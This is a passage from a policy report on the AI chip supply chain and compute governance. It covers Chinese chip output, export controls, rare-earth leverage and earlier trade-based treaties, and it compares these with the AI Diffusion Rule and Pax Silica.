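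China's share of AI chip output looks larger when measured by number of chips than by computing power. DIGITIMES (2026) forecast in April that Chinese firms would ship 2.1 million high-end AI chips this year, or 13 per cent of the world's. If those chips are as fast on average as Huawei's, they amount to 1.25 million H100-equivalents, or 3 to 4 per cent of world output. Estimates of Huawei's 2025 volume, at least, agree closely. Epoch AI puts it at 800,000 chips, and The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market* reports a count of 812,000 by the research firm IDC.

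Forecasts differ more. Epoch AI thinks Huawei could make about a million H100-equivalents a year by 2028 using only Chinese HBM, while Nvidia may make nearly 100 million. If Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese makers could supply that year, which Epoch AI considers implausible, it would make 11 million. In an optimistic scenario for the expansion of Chinese memory production, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million in 2030.

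*China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, is more pessimistic about China's prospects, arguing that Huawei would produce less than half of Nvidia's output even if it increased production a hundredfold by 2027. This is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's figure of 880,000 for Huawei's output, which would grow to 88 million. The claim could be right if it covers only chips with Chinese HBM, of which Huawei makes about 120,000 H100-equivalents in 2026.

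According to SemiAnalysis, SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it made nothing else. If memory were plentiful, 20 million dies would provide 5 million H100-equivalents, at two dies per chip and half an H100 per chip. Charlie Chan of Morgan Stanley, quoted in The Straits Times, sees the effective gap narrowing as Huawei improves its packaging and networks. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, thinks China is "probably many years behind".

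All of these forecasts put China far behind in 2028, but it could still exceed a compute threshold. At the sustained speed assumed earlier, 880,000 H100-equivalents perform about 3 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations in 100 days. If Huawei's chips from this one poor year were gathered in one place, they could exceed a limit of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in five weeks and one of 10<sup>28</sup> in 11 months. In practice it would take longer, because of Huawei's software and because almost half of that compute is in 950PRs, whose slow memory makes them poorly suited to training.

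### Whether the controls slow China or pay for its industry

Supporters of export controls can point to shortages in the parts of the supply chain that the United States restricts. SMIC has no EUV machines and makes chips half as dense as TSMC's. Chinese firms bought HBM easily until the December 2024 controls, and now pay several times the normal price for it through unofficial channels. The Council on Foreign Relations says that three million H200s sold to China in 2026 would provide more compute than China could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. That agrees with Epoch AI's estimates, under which three million H200s would match about three years of Huawei's production.

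The opposing argument is that by keeping Nvidia out, the controls guarantee customers for Huawei and SMIC, whose products few would otherwise choose. James calls the result a captive market. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reports that the research firm TrendForce expects foreign suppliers' share of the Chinese AI server market to fall from 34 per cent in 2025 to 21 per cent in 2026. In the second quarter of 2026, SMIC's revenue passed $3 billion for the first time, its profit nearly tripled, and it was using 93.7 per cent of its capacity while raising prices. SMIC can use that income to build factories. Epoch AI describes a similar effect in software, where Chinese developers who cannot get enough Nvidia chips have to find and fix the faults in Huawei's tools.

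SMIC's accounts are weaker evidence of advanced chip production than they seem. The company attributed its record third quarter largely to power-management, specialty memory and controller chips (Ma, 2026, *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*). Demand for these chips comes partly from the AI boom, but SMIC can make them without its scarce 7-nanometre lines.

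Weak Chinese demand for the H200, which the United States decided to license in January 2026, is partial evidence that American controls are not the only thing protecting Huawei. The H200 is about twice as fast as Huawei's Ascend 950, but Bessent said in November that there had been a "paucity of orders", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. The 25 per cent fee and the American conditions may have put some buyers off. But Beijing has also been urging companies to use Chinese chips, and customers have reason to doubt that a supply Washington reopened in January will stay open. The Chinese observers whom Ma interviewed about SMIC say the move to domestic chips is irreversible whether the United States tightens or relaxes its controls.

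The two sides are mostly describing different export controls. Refusing to sell China finished processors gives Chinese factories customers, while refusing to sell it lithography machines and HBM limits what those factories can make. Output in 2026 suggests that the second effect is much larger so far, since Huawei can sell everything it makes at rising prices and still can't make enough. More revenue can't quickly fix the shortage, because nobody will sell China an EUV machine. Over ten years that revenue might pay for China to develop its own, and the protected market could then turn out to have mattered more.

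Hardly any of this evidence shows what China would have done without the controls. Beijing was funding its chip industry before October 2022, and Huawei had learned from the 2020 ban on its orders at TSMC how quickly it could lose access to a foreign foundry.

### Rare earths

China also controls a bottleneck in the chip supply chain, the refining of rare earths. These are 17 metals used in powerful magnets, lasers and protective coatings. The ores are fairly common, but separating the metals is difficult and polluting. The International Energy Agency puts China's share of refining at about 90 per cent, and its share of the strongest magnets slightly higher. The chip industry buys only a small part of the supply, but its requirements are strict. Rare-earth magnets position the wafer inside a lithography machine, and coatings containing yttrium, another rare earth product, protect the chambers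 in which factories etch circuits.

In April 2025 China began requiring export licences for seven rare earth metals. That October it announced a much wider rule that closely resembled the American foreign direct product rule. A company outside China would have needed a Chinese licence to export certain products if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of their value. Officials would have reviewed case by case any sales for making chips at 14 nanometres or finer.

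China never fully applied the October rule. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea three weeks after the announcement, and China suspended the rule for a year. The United States in turn suspended its extension of the Entity List to affiliates of listed firms. China had thus already used rare earths to win a relaxation of American chip controls. The wider trade truce now runs until 10 January 2027, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

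This changes how small a coalition could be and still control chip supply. The Netherlands may host the only seller of EUV machines, but it cannot easily use that position against a country that can cut off the supply of magnets for those machines. A coalition would need enough members and large enough stockpiles to withstand the retaliation. The retaliation would also harm carmakers, wind-turbine manufacturers and arms companies, which would press their governments to settle.

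China's leverage from rare earths probably won't last as long as ASML's. Chip factories need only small amounts, which they can stockpile or smuggle, and other countries can build refineries in several years if they accept the cost and pollution. Pax Silica, an American-led grouping on chip supply chains, is partly an attempt to secure such minerals. Until the new refineries are running, though, if the coalition threatens to cut off China's supply of chips or machines, China can respond with a threat to withhold rare earths, which the coalition's members would find hard to ignore.

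### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

China objects in principle to the kind of regime that a few chip-making states might set up without it. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 opposes "forming exclusive groups" to hold back other countries' AI, and the use of technological monopolies to disrupt the AI supply chain. Asia Times (2026) reports that China also formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mainly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July.

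China's objection is to being excluded, and it has been willing to talk to the United States directly. After a three-day summit in Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Such a channel could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it depends on each government choosing to tell the other what happened.

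The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after BIS issued its rule on remote access. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that they had also agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that no AI system should launch a major military operation by itself. Neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). At the same gathering, Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

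Neither government has announced inspections, chip counts or any other way to verify these agreements. Compute verification would not help much with the military agreement, because counting the processors in a data centre does not show whether an officer approved a strike. Checking that would require access to procedures and software that armed forces keep secret. The disputes over chips remain unresolved. The two presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

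### A regime with China and without it

If the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands set up a regime and China stayed out, they could register almost all new AI compute at the factory, because their companies supply about 97 per cent of it. They would also keep considerable leverage over every country except China. Huawei has been exploring sales to Malaysia and Egypt, but it can't yet meet demand at home, so a country that refused the regime's terms could not just buy Huawei's Ascend chips instead. That may change around 2030 if Chinese memory production grows as quickly as optimists expect.

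Such a regime would not be effectively universal at most of the proposed thresholds. China's factories now add about 1.1 million H100-equivalents a year to the outside stock, roughly five times what smugglers add by CSET's estimate. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the compute available to China at 2.8 million H100-equivalents (range 1.8 to 4.8 million). Some of this is rented abroad, where the regime might reach it. But the central estimate is close to the 2.9 million needed for a 100-day run of 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP, and reaching a limit of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in the same time would take only a tenth as many.

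If China joined, its supply chain would be fairly easy to inspect, because it is concentrated too. Inspectors could start with one advanced foundry and two or three makers of HBM, and compare the records from each layer of the chain. Every 950DT takes two logic dies and four stacks of memory, for example, so a factory that received 400,000 stacks and declared 80,000 chips would have to account for the other 80,000 stacks. This check wouldn't work for the 950PR, which seems to use memory closer to the kind found in phones. For that chip, inspectors would have to count dies at SMIC and at any factories that Huawei runs itself. Huawei would also have to reveal who makes its HBM.

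China would expect the same access in return. Most of the world's AI compute is in the United States, so American companies would have to open far more to inspectors than Chinese companies would. The US president also opposes global regulation.

Membership would also be harder to enforce on China than on a state that imports its chips. If Malaysia expelled the inspectors, it would keep its existing chips but get no more, whereas China would keep its chips and go on making over a million H100-equivalents a year. Having inspectors in China's factories would still be valuable, because the other members would know how much compute China had when it left and could estimate how fast the total was growing.

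Offering chips might persuade China to join, but the few orders for H200s suggest that an old model at a high price is not enough. Nvidia's newest processors would be more tempting, but the United States would have to sell its main rival the hardware its export controls are meant to withhold. The offer will also be worth less to China as CXMT and SMIC expand.

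## How three earlier treaties used trade against non-members

Three earlier agreements restrict trade with states that stay outside them. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and every UN member state has joined it. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) runs the Chemical Weapons Convention, which had 193 members and four states outside it in August 2025, according to the OPCW's *Annual Report on the Implementation of the Action Plan* (2025). The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 has 191 members if North Korea, which withdrew in 2003, still counts as one.

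Nearly every state has joined each of the three treaties, so membership totals are a poor test of whether trade pressure worked. The reasons reluctant states joined or stayed out are a better test.

### The ban on trading CFCs with outsiders

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were cheap gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In the 1980s a few chemical companies in rich countries made most of the world's supply, and the American company DuPont made about a quarter. But CFCs weren't hard to make, and China and India already had factories. If the rich countries alone had agreed to stop, production could have moved to other countries.

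To address this problem, the trade rules in UNEP's *Article 4* required members to stop importing the main CFCs from non-members on 1 January 1990 and stop exporting to them on 1 January 1993. Members also agreed to list products that contain CFCs and stop importing those products from non-members. A non-member that made its own CFCs could therefore lose foreign customers for its refrigerators and car air conditioners. Members also considered banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards washed in CFC solvent. Experts found this impracticable, presumably because nobody can tell from a finished board how the factory cleaned it.

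The export rule was weaker at first. The 1987 version of UNEP's *Article 4* barred only developing-country members from exporting to non-members. Rich members could still export, but from 1993 they could no longer subtract those exports when calculating their own consumption, according to the treaty text in *Gesetzblatt GBl DDR Teil 2 1989 Seite 181* (1989), the East German law gazette. Every tonne they sold to a non-member would have counted against their domestic allowance. This accounting rule would not have restrained developing countries, which had ten extra years before their own limits applied.

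Members may trade as usual with a state that has not joined if a meeting of the members finds that the state keeps all the limits and reports its data. Trade therefore depends on compliance, which states usually show by joining. A member that has not accepted the limits on a particular chemical counts as a non-member for that chemical.

China and India at first stayed out of the Montreal Protocol. Both expected to need far more refrigerators, and neither had caused much of the damage to the ozone layer. In 1990 the members created the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay poorer ones the cost of complying. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992, a few months before the export ban began. The money and the approaching ban probably both mattered, but the timing doesn't show which mattered more. Rich countries had paid $2.27 billion into the fund by July 2007, according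 to economist Scott Barrett's *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008).

Barrett points out that the ozone negotiators had other advantages. Ozone loss harms every country, mainly by causing skin cancer, and replacing CFCs was fairly cheap. The companies that made CFCs were also the best placed to make the replacements, so the treaty gave them a new market for the one they lost.

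Timor-Leste became the last state to ratify in September 2009, 22 years after the first signatures. But universal membership did not guarantee compliance. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that air samples showed rising emissions of CFC-11, one of the main gases, although every member should have stopped making it by 2010. The members' own reports had not revealed this. Later measurements traced much of the increase to eastern China.

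### Why it matters how many others have joined

Without trade measures, a state can enjoy a healthier ozone layer while others pay for it, so it has little reason to join however many others do. Barrett, in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, argues that trade restrictions change this. Once members refuse to trade with outsiders, each state prefers to join if enough others have. It joins when:

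*value of access to members' goods > cost of compliance + what it could gain outside*

The value of access to members' goods grows as more states join, which creates a tipping point. In an example with ten identical states, access to each member's goods is worth $10 million a year to every other state. Complying costs $30 million, and a state outside the treaty can earn $15 million by selling the banned product. Joining therefore pays only if access is worth more than $45 million, which takes at least five trading partners inside the treaty.

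If three states have joined, a fourth would gain access worth only $30 million, so it stays out. The three members have just two partners each and would do better to leave. If six have joined, a seventh would gain $60 million, so it joins. That makes joining more attractive to the eighth, and eventually all ten are members. With exactly five members, membership could grow or shrink, because the outsiders would want to join while the members, with four partners each, would want to leave.

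This leaves out the trade with other outsiders that a state gives up by joining. If that trade is also worth $10 million per state, joining is worthwhile only once at least seven partners have joined. With seven, the state gains $70 million and loses $20 million, for a net gain of $50 million, just above the $45 million it needs.

Reaching the tipping point is difficult because the first states to join would lose by joining. Barrett (1997), in *The strategy of trade sanctions in international environmental agreements*, finds that a credible threat of sanctions may sustain full cooperation if the treaty also has a minimum participation clause, which delays the treaty until enough states have ratified it. In the example, if the treaty starts only with six members, the early signatories lose nothing while they wait. The Montreal Protocol needed 11 ratifications, from states that together accounted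 for two-thirds of world consumption.

Payments can also lower the tipping point. If a fund paid each joining state $20 million, access would have to be worth only $25 million, so three partners would be enough. But trade pressure would fail if one of the ten states wanted a weapon that the treaty forbids and valued it at $200 million, because access to the other nine is worth only $90 million. It also fails against a state with good substitutes. If a state's own products reduced the value of access from $10 million to $4 million per member, nine partners would be worth only $36 million, and without the fund's payment it would stay out even if every other state joined.

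Outsiders also have to believe the threat, even though an embargo would reduce the members' own sales. Barrett thinks the Montreal threat was credible because the members feared that production would otherwise move to non-members and undo their cuts. When Russia threatened not to comply in the 1990s, the other members signalled that they might restrict its trade. Barrett thinks this persuaded Russia to comply, though Russia also received foreign aid to close its CFC factories.

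He writes that the members never had to impose the trade restrictions. But the bans legally applied to every state that was still outside the treaty in 1990, so he presumably means that no important trading state stayed out long enough to suffer much from them.

Barrett and his co-authors see the same mechanism in the international rules for oil tankers, which now cover more than 99 per cent of the oil that ships carry. Their article in the Oman Observer, *How to enforce climate agreements with trade measures*, argues that pressure on the remaining states grew as others took part. Eichner and Pethig (2015) are less confident. In *Forging a Global Environmental Agreement through Trade Sanctions on Free Riders?*, they model a treaty whose members threaten to embargo outsiders. The embargo holds a global agreement together in some cases, but in others it is unnecessary, ineffective or even counterproductive.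 The result depends partly on how much the countries differ, which an example with ten identical states can't show.

### Chemicals with military uses

The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts dangerous chemicals into three schedules with different trade rules, as Rautenbach and Kumar of the OPCW describe in *Chemical Weapons Convention*. Schedule 1 covers weapons such as sarin and chemicals one step away from them. Members may transfer these only to other members, for purposes such as medical research, and no member may hold more than a tonne in total for those purposes. Schedule 2 covers ingredients with modest civilian uses, such as thiodiglycol, which dyers use on textiles but which can also be made into mustard gas. The treaty has barred members from trading these with non-members since April 2000, except for some dilute mixtures and consumer goods.

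Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry uses in bulk, such as phosgene for making plastics. A non-member can still buy them if its government certifies who will use them and for what purpose, and that nobody will resell them. The convention's trade restrictions are therefore weakest for the chemicals whose loss would do the most harm to a non-member's economy.

Rautenbach and Kumar credit the trade measures with promoting universal membership but give no examples. The United States may be a good one. In 1997 American chemical companies warned that they could lose up to $600 million a year in exports if their country stayed out, and the Senate approved the convention days before it took effect. Senators had other reasons too, but the sort of pressure Barrett describes worked here on the most powerful state in the world.

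The Chemical Weapons Convention's trade restrictions have not persuaded the four states still outside to join. Israel signed in 1993 but never ratified. Egypt announced that year that it would join only if Israel joined the NPT, according to the Acronym Institute. Israeli officials say they won't ratify before their neighbours do, according to The Forward. Neither government's refusal is about access to chemicals. North Korea doesn't answer the OPCW's invitations. South Sudan, the newest of the four states, sends observers to meetings and may just be slow to join.

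Syria joined under a different kind of pressure, the threat of American air strikes. Its foreign minister announced the decision in September 2013 (McBain, 2013, *Syria*), three weeks after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus. OPCW investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force used sarin in 2017, more than three years after the country joined.

Even honest members have trouble keeping consistent records. Rautenbach and Kumar report that exporting and importing countries have long declared different quantities of a chemical traded between them. Causes include clerical errors, weak national laws, and shipments that leave in December and arrive in January. Governments also disagreed about what counted as an import until they settled on a definition in 2008. When the figures don't match, OPCW staff write to both governments and encourage them to resolve the difference.

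### Nuclear supply and the exemption for India

The NPT allows five states to keep nuclear weapons and forbids its other members to acquire them. A member may sell nuclear material or specialised equipment to a state outside the five, whether or not that state has joined the treaty, only if the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can inspect how the buyer uses it. These inspections, called safeguards, must cover the goods sold and the material made with them.

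In 1974 India tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In 1992 the group adopted a stricter condition of supply, comprehensive safeguards, which requires any buyer outside the five recognized nuclear-weapon states to accept inspection of all its nuclear material, including what it produces itself. A state could in principle meet this condition without joining the NPT. Argentina and Brazil accepted full inspections in 1991, and Argentina joined the treaty in 1995 and Brazil in 1998. Both relied on foreign suppliers, but both had also recently replaced military governments, so it is hard to know how much the supply conditions contributed.

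India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan have never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The first three have nuclear weapons, which they would have had to give up to join, and they valued the weapons more than access to reactor fuel.

North Korea shows what can happen when suppliers break a promise. The Soviet Union persuaded it to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 by offering to supply power reactors, then never built them. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 1993, suspended the withdrawal a day before it took effect, and left for good in January 2003. The treaty requires only three months' notice, and North Korea argued that it had already served all but one day of that in 1993. It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

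Iran may be the next to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its lawmakers put forward a withdrawal bill in September 2026, and many of them argued that staying in would bring "nothing but losses" (John, 2026, *Iran considers exiting Non-Proliferation Treaty*). In late October the head of the parliament's national security committee said the plan was legally ready if the country had the will to carry it out (凤凰网, 2026, *伊朗议会官员：退出《不扩散核武器条约》计划已准备就绪*). Members were still debating it in mid-November. Iran has been at war with the United States this year and is already under heavy sanctions. It has little trade left to lose, so a threat to cut off its trade has little force.

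India shows that a state outside a treaty can outlast suppliers' trade restrictions. RIA Novosti's *Nuclear Suppliers Group refuses to approve uranium sales to India* (2008) describes a 34-year ban on nuclear trade with India, which slightly overstates the restrictions, since France and the Soviet Union both sold it some nuclear goods in that time. The restrictions hurt India, which has little uranium of its own, and by 2008 its reactors were running at roughly half capacity. But India still built reactors and weapons, and it tested weapons again in 1998.

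On 6 September 2008, after American lobbying, the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its requirement for comprehensive safeguards. The exemption allows sales to the part of India's nuclear programme that the IAEA inspects. India had promised to separate its civilian plants from its military ones, continue its moratorium on testing and adopt the group's export rules. The decision was formally unanimous, but the peace organisation WILPF accused the United States of strong-arming six governments that had objected.

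In *Statement by Prime Minister Dr. Manmohan Singh on the Nuclear Suppliers Group* (Singh, 2008), India's prime minister welcomed the end of the "technology denial regime". The Arms Control Association's *Statement on Civil Nuclear Cooperation with India* (2008) called the exemption a "nonproliferation disaster of historic proportions". Both reactions make sense, because India gained most of the trade that members enjoy and kept its weapons, so it now has almost no economic reason to join. Other governments also learned that the suppliers might give in to a large enough state that waited long enough. But India agreed to open 14 of its 22 reactors to inspection, far more than before. The suppliers gave up leverage over membership in return for wider inspections, though importing fuel for the inspected reactors leaves India more of its own uranium for bombs.

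### What the successful case had in its favour

| | Montreal Protocol | Chemical Weapons Convention | NPT and Nuclear Suppliers Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes for members' goods | Outsiders could make CFCs but could not replace lost export markets | Schedule 3 chemicals stay on sale, and few states depend on the rest | A determined state can build its own industry over decades |
| Concentration of suppliers | A few companies made most CFCs | Many chemical companies in many countries | A few states sell reactors and fuel |
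| Military value of staying out | None | Considerable for a few states | Very high for a few states |
| Consistency of enforcement | High | High for Schedules 1 and 2, with no ban for Schedule 3 | Weakened by the exemption for India |

Three treaties are too few to separate the effects of these four factors, especially since all four favoured the Montreal Protocol. Military value does seem to explain most of the remaining holdouts. Concentrated supply alone achieved less than one might expect. Only a few countries could sell India a reactor, but India still acquired nuclear weapons and, eventually, reactor fuel.

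Consistency depends partly on the other factors. Nobody had a strategic reason to excuse a country from the CFC rules, whereas the United States wanted India as a partner. China has also continued to build reactors in Pakistan since joining the suppliers' group in 2004, arguing that earlier agreements cover them.

### How AI chips compare

AI chips come from fewer firms than any of these goods, and most countries have no substitute for them. For a country that mainly wants to run data centres, the benefits of access would probably outweigh the burden of inspections by far, and trade pressure could work about as well as it did for CFCs. China can make some of its own chips and sees military value in AI, so its position is closer to India's in the decades before 2008. Nvidia would also have less to gain than DuPont did, because it has no replacement product to sell to customers it cuts off.

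China may find the promise of chips harder to believe than the threat of being denied them. The United States has refused to sell it the best chips for years, so China has little reason to doubt that the refusal would continue. It has much more reason to doubt that the United States would supply those chips if China accepted inspections. North Korea never received the reactors it was promised, which is a discouraging precedent.

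Several draft AI agreements take the NPT as their model, but nuclear inspectors have an easier job in some ways. In *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) call compute the closest equivalent to uranium in AI, then point out where the comparison fails. An inspector can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, but a calculation leaves no physical trace on the chip. Inspectors can also decide how often to visit by estimating how long a state would need to make enough material for one bomb, but nobody can yet make a similar estimate for a dangerous AI model.

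The official membership counts also leave out Taiwan, which cannot join most UN treaties because China claims it. The IAEA inspects Taiwan's nuclear facilities anyway, under an arrangement that also involves the United States. A chip agreement would need a similar arrangement from the start, since TSMC makes nearly all the world's AI processors in Taiwan.

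## Market access as an incentive in the AI Diffusion Rule and Pax Silica

China has reason to doubt that accepting inspections would earn it good chips, but the United States has never cut off most other countries. Since 2025 it has tried twice to use access to influence those countries' behaviour. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last week in January 2025, would have let foreign data centres buy more chips if they accepted security and reporting conditions. The Trump administration dropped it four months later. Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025, offers membership of a group that covers most of the chip supply chain and asks for much less in return.

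### Three groups of countries

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* sorted every country into one of three groups. The United States and 18 allies, including Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, could buy chips almost freely. The roughly two dozen countries under an American arms embargo, plus Macau, remained under the existing near-ban. According to Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025), about 150 countries fell into the middle group, and the rule limited how much computing power exporters could send them.

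CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* converts the AI Diffusion Rule's chip limits into H100-equivalents. A company in a middle country could buy up to 1,699 without a licence if BIS was notified. Larger orders counted towards a national allocation of 49,901, which had to last until the end of 2027. To get more, the company could apply to become a "national validated end user" with its own limit, which started at about 100,000 for 2025 and rose to 270,000 for 2026 and 320,000 for 2027.

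Companies from the United States and its 18 allies could apply for a universal version of this status, which let them build in many countries under one authorisation. They could place no more than 25 per cent of their total AI computing power outside the top group, and no more than 7 per cent in any one middle country. American companies also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States.

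In return, a universal user had to meet 19 requirements. It had to report where it installed chips, protect them in transit, vet staff, keep records and dispose of old hardware securely. It also had to investigate its customers and notify the authorities when it trained an advanced model, which the rule defined as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. The strictest requirements protected model weights, the numbers that encode what a trained model has learned.

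These conditions are much closer to a compute verification regime than an ordinary export licence is, because they continue after delivery and cover how the chips are used. But the companies reported the information themselves, and only to the US government.

### What compliance would have bought in Malaysia

Malaysia had the most to lose, according to CSIS. Its data centres had a capacity of 100 MW in 2023, and the research firm SemiAnalysis projected about 3,500 MW by 2027, nearly half of it built for Nvidia's AI chips. The table shows what a company there could have obtained under the rule. The last column assumes that all the chips work on one model at the sustained speed used earlier.

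| Route | Most H100-equivalents | Main condition | Time to reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders | 1,699 | Notice to BIS | 4.7 years |
| National allocation | 49,901, shared by the whole country | A licence | 58 days |
| National validated end user | About 320,000 by the end of 2027 | Security standards and approval by four US departments | 9 days |

One Malaysian company that qualified could have installed about 320,000 H100-equivalents, more than six times the 50,000 that the rest of the country could import under the allocation. CSIS values 50,000 H100s at roughly $1.25 billion, so the authorisation would have let the company buy about $8 billion worth of hardware. A site draws about 1 MW for every thousand H100-equivalents, so the national allocation would have filled 50 MW of the roughly 1,700 MW planned for Nvidia chips, and the authorisation 320 MW. Malaysia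 would have needed about five such companies, or several large foreign ones, to fill the data centres it was planning.

Foreign companies would have helped less than their size suggests. A cloud company with two million H100-equivalents worldwide could have put at most 140,000 in Malaysia under the 7 per cent limit. Oracle had planned to spend $6.5 billion there, which would probably have taken it over its limit. One of its executives published three long objections to the rule within two months.

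Qualifying would also have been expensive. Applicants had to show that they were cutting their dependence on Chinese suppliers, and many middle countries had built their data centres with cheap Chinese networking equipment. Some of Malaysia's best customers were also Chinese. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, was expected to lease 628 MW of data-centre capacity there by 2027.

According to CSIS, the rule aimed to keep middle countries at least a generation behind the frontier, which it set at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. The caps alone could not have done this, because a country that put its whole basic allocation in one building could have reached that threshold in two months. The authorised companies could have passed it in nine days, so the rule relied on them to report their training runs.

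The offer would also have shrunk relative to the world's AI compute. If that compute kept growing 3.3-fold a year, it would grow nearly 11-fold between the end of 2025 and the end of 2027, while an authorised company's limit would grow 3.2-fold.

### Objections, withdrawal and separate deals

Brookings predicted that the rule would reduce demand for American chips and push middle-tier countries towards other suppliers, including Chinese ones. It also expected a few favoured American companies to dominate the market. Each could place 7 per cent of its worldwide computing power in any one of these countries, and so 21 per cent in three of them. It would therefore probably pick the largest markets and neglect the rest.

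CSIS was more worried about resentment. The rule put Poland and the Baltic states, firm American allies, in the same group as Yemen. CSIS thought some middle countries might join forces to build more modest AI technology that Washington did not control. It also noted that the rule restricted only the unpublished weights of advanced models trained on American chips, which perversely gave a company that wanted to avoid the paperwork a reason to release its model to everyone.

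Some middle countries would have gained from the rule. Buyers in parts of the Middle East and Central Asia had previously needed a licence for any advanced chip, and the rule would have let them place small orders without one. This would have improved access for the United Arab Emirates (UAE) but restricted it for Malaysia, which had been buying freely. A country that can already buy chips freely is unlikely to see conditional access as a reward.

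On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. According to Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies*, BIS asked exporters to investigate their customers more closely but allowed for cooperation with countries that the rule would have restricted.

The Gulf states took advantage of this almost at once. That month the United States and the UAE announced a 5,000 MW AI campus in Abu Dhabi, and the UAE promised to finance American data centres at least as large as its own. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised exports of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each to G42, an Emirati company, and Humain, a Saudi one. By CSIS's conversion, that is about 130,000 H100-equivalents per company, more than two and a half times what either country could have imported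 under its national allocation by the end of 2027. Both companies had to meet security and reporting requirements, which the department didn't specify in its announcement.

Separate deals let Washington adjust the terms to each buyer, but they make it hard for other countries to know what they would have to do to get the same treatment. Under the Diffusion Rule, a Malaysian company could at least read the 19 requirements and estimate what they would cost. The Gulf deals also rewarded investment in the United States, which provides no evidence of how anyone uses the chips.

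Washington permitted H200 sales to China in January 2026 with narrower safeguards. An independent laboratory in the United States has to test the chips before export, and an exporter can send China no more than half as much computing power as it sells to American customers in the same product. Buyers need procedures to keep out unauthorised remote users. The laboratory can confirm that the chips are H200s and nothing faster, but nobody has to report what they are later used to train. The government's 25 per cent share, which Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) describes as a tariff, gives the Treasury an interest in the volume of sales.

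### Who has joined Pax Silica

Seven countries signed the original Pax Silica declaration in December 2025: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 there were 25 signatories, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026). A separate statement on expanding access to AI had 35 signatories, including some of the same countries. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) reports that nine parties joined Pax Silica at a single summit in June.

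The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* lists the Netherlands among the founders, but the Netherlands is not one of ITIF's seven. *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026) says the country joined with Germany at the June summit. The Japanese companies in the table make about half of the world's silicon wafers for advanced electronics, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Dissecting the “Pax” in Pax Silica and Manila’s Opportunity*.

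| Step in the supply chain | Where the main suppliers are | Has the host signed? |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | United States (Nvidia, AMD, Google) | Yes |
| EUV machines and optics | Netherlands (ASML), Germany (Zeiss) | Yes |
| Silicon wafers | Japan (Shin-Etsu, SUMCO) | Yes |
| AI processors | Taiwan (TSMC) | No, but it endorses the principles |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea (SK hynix, Samsung), United States (Micron) | Yes |
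| Rare-earth refining | China | No |

Taiwan attended the launch as a guest. On 27 January 2026, Taiwan and the United States signed a joint statement that endorsed the declaration's principles but did not cover whether Taiwan would sign the declaration itself (Sean Lin, 2026, *Lai: Taiwan-U.S. joint statement a boost to economic security*). Jacob Helberg, the American official who runs Pax Silica, had said a month earlier that Taiwan's signing depended on agreeing a text. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, counts Taiwan in the group, alongside 24 countries and the European Union. Those 24 and the EU make up ITIF's 25, so Taiwan had presumably still not signed in August.

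Taiwan's missing signature may not matter much in practice, because American law already applies to TSMC. It would matter if Pax Silica became a treaty with votes and inspectors, because Taiwan, which hosts nearly all AI processor production, would have no formal say.

### What the declarations require

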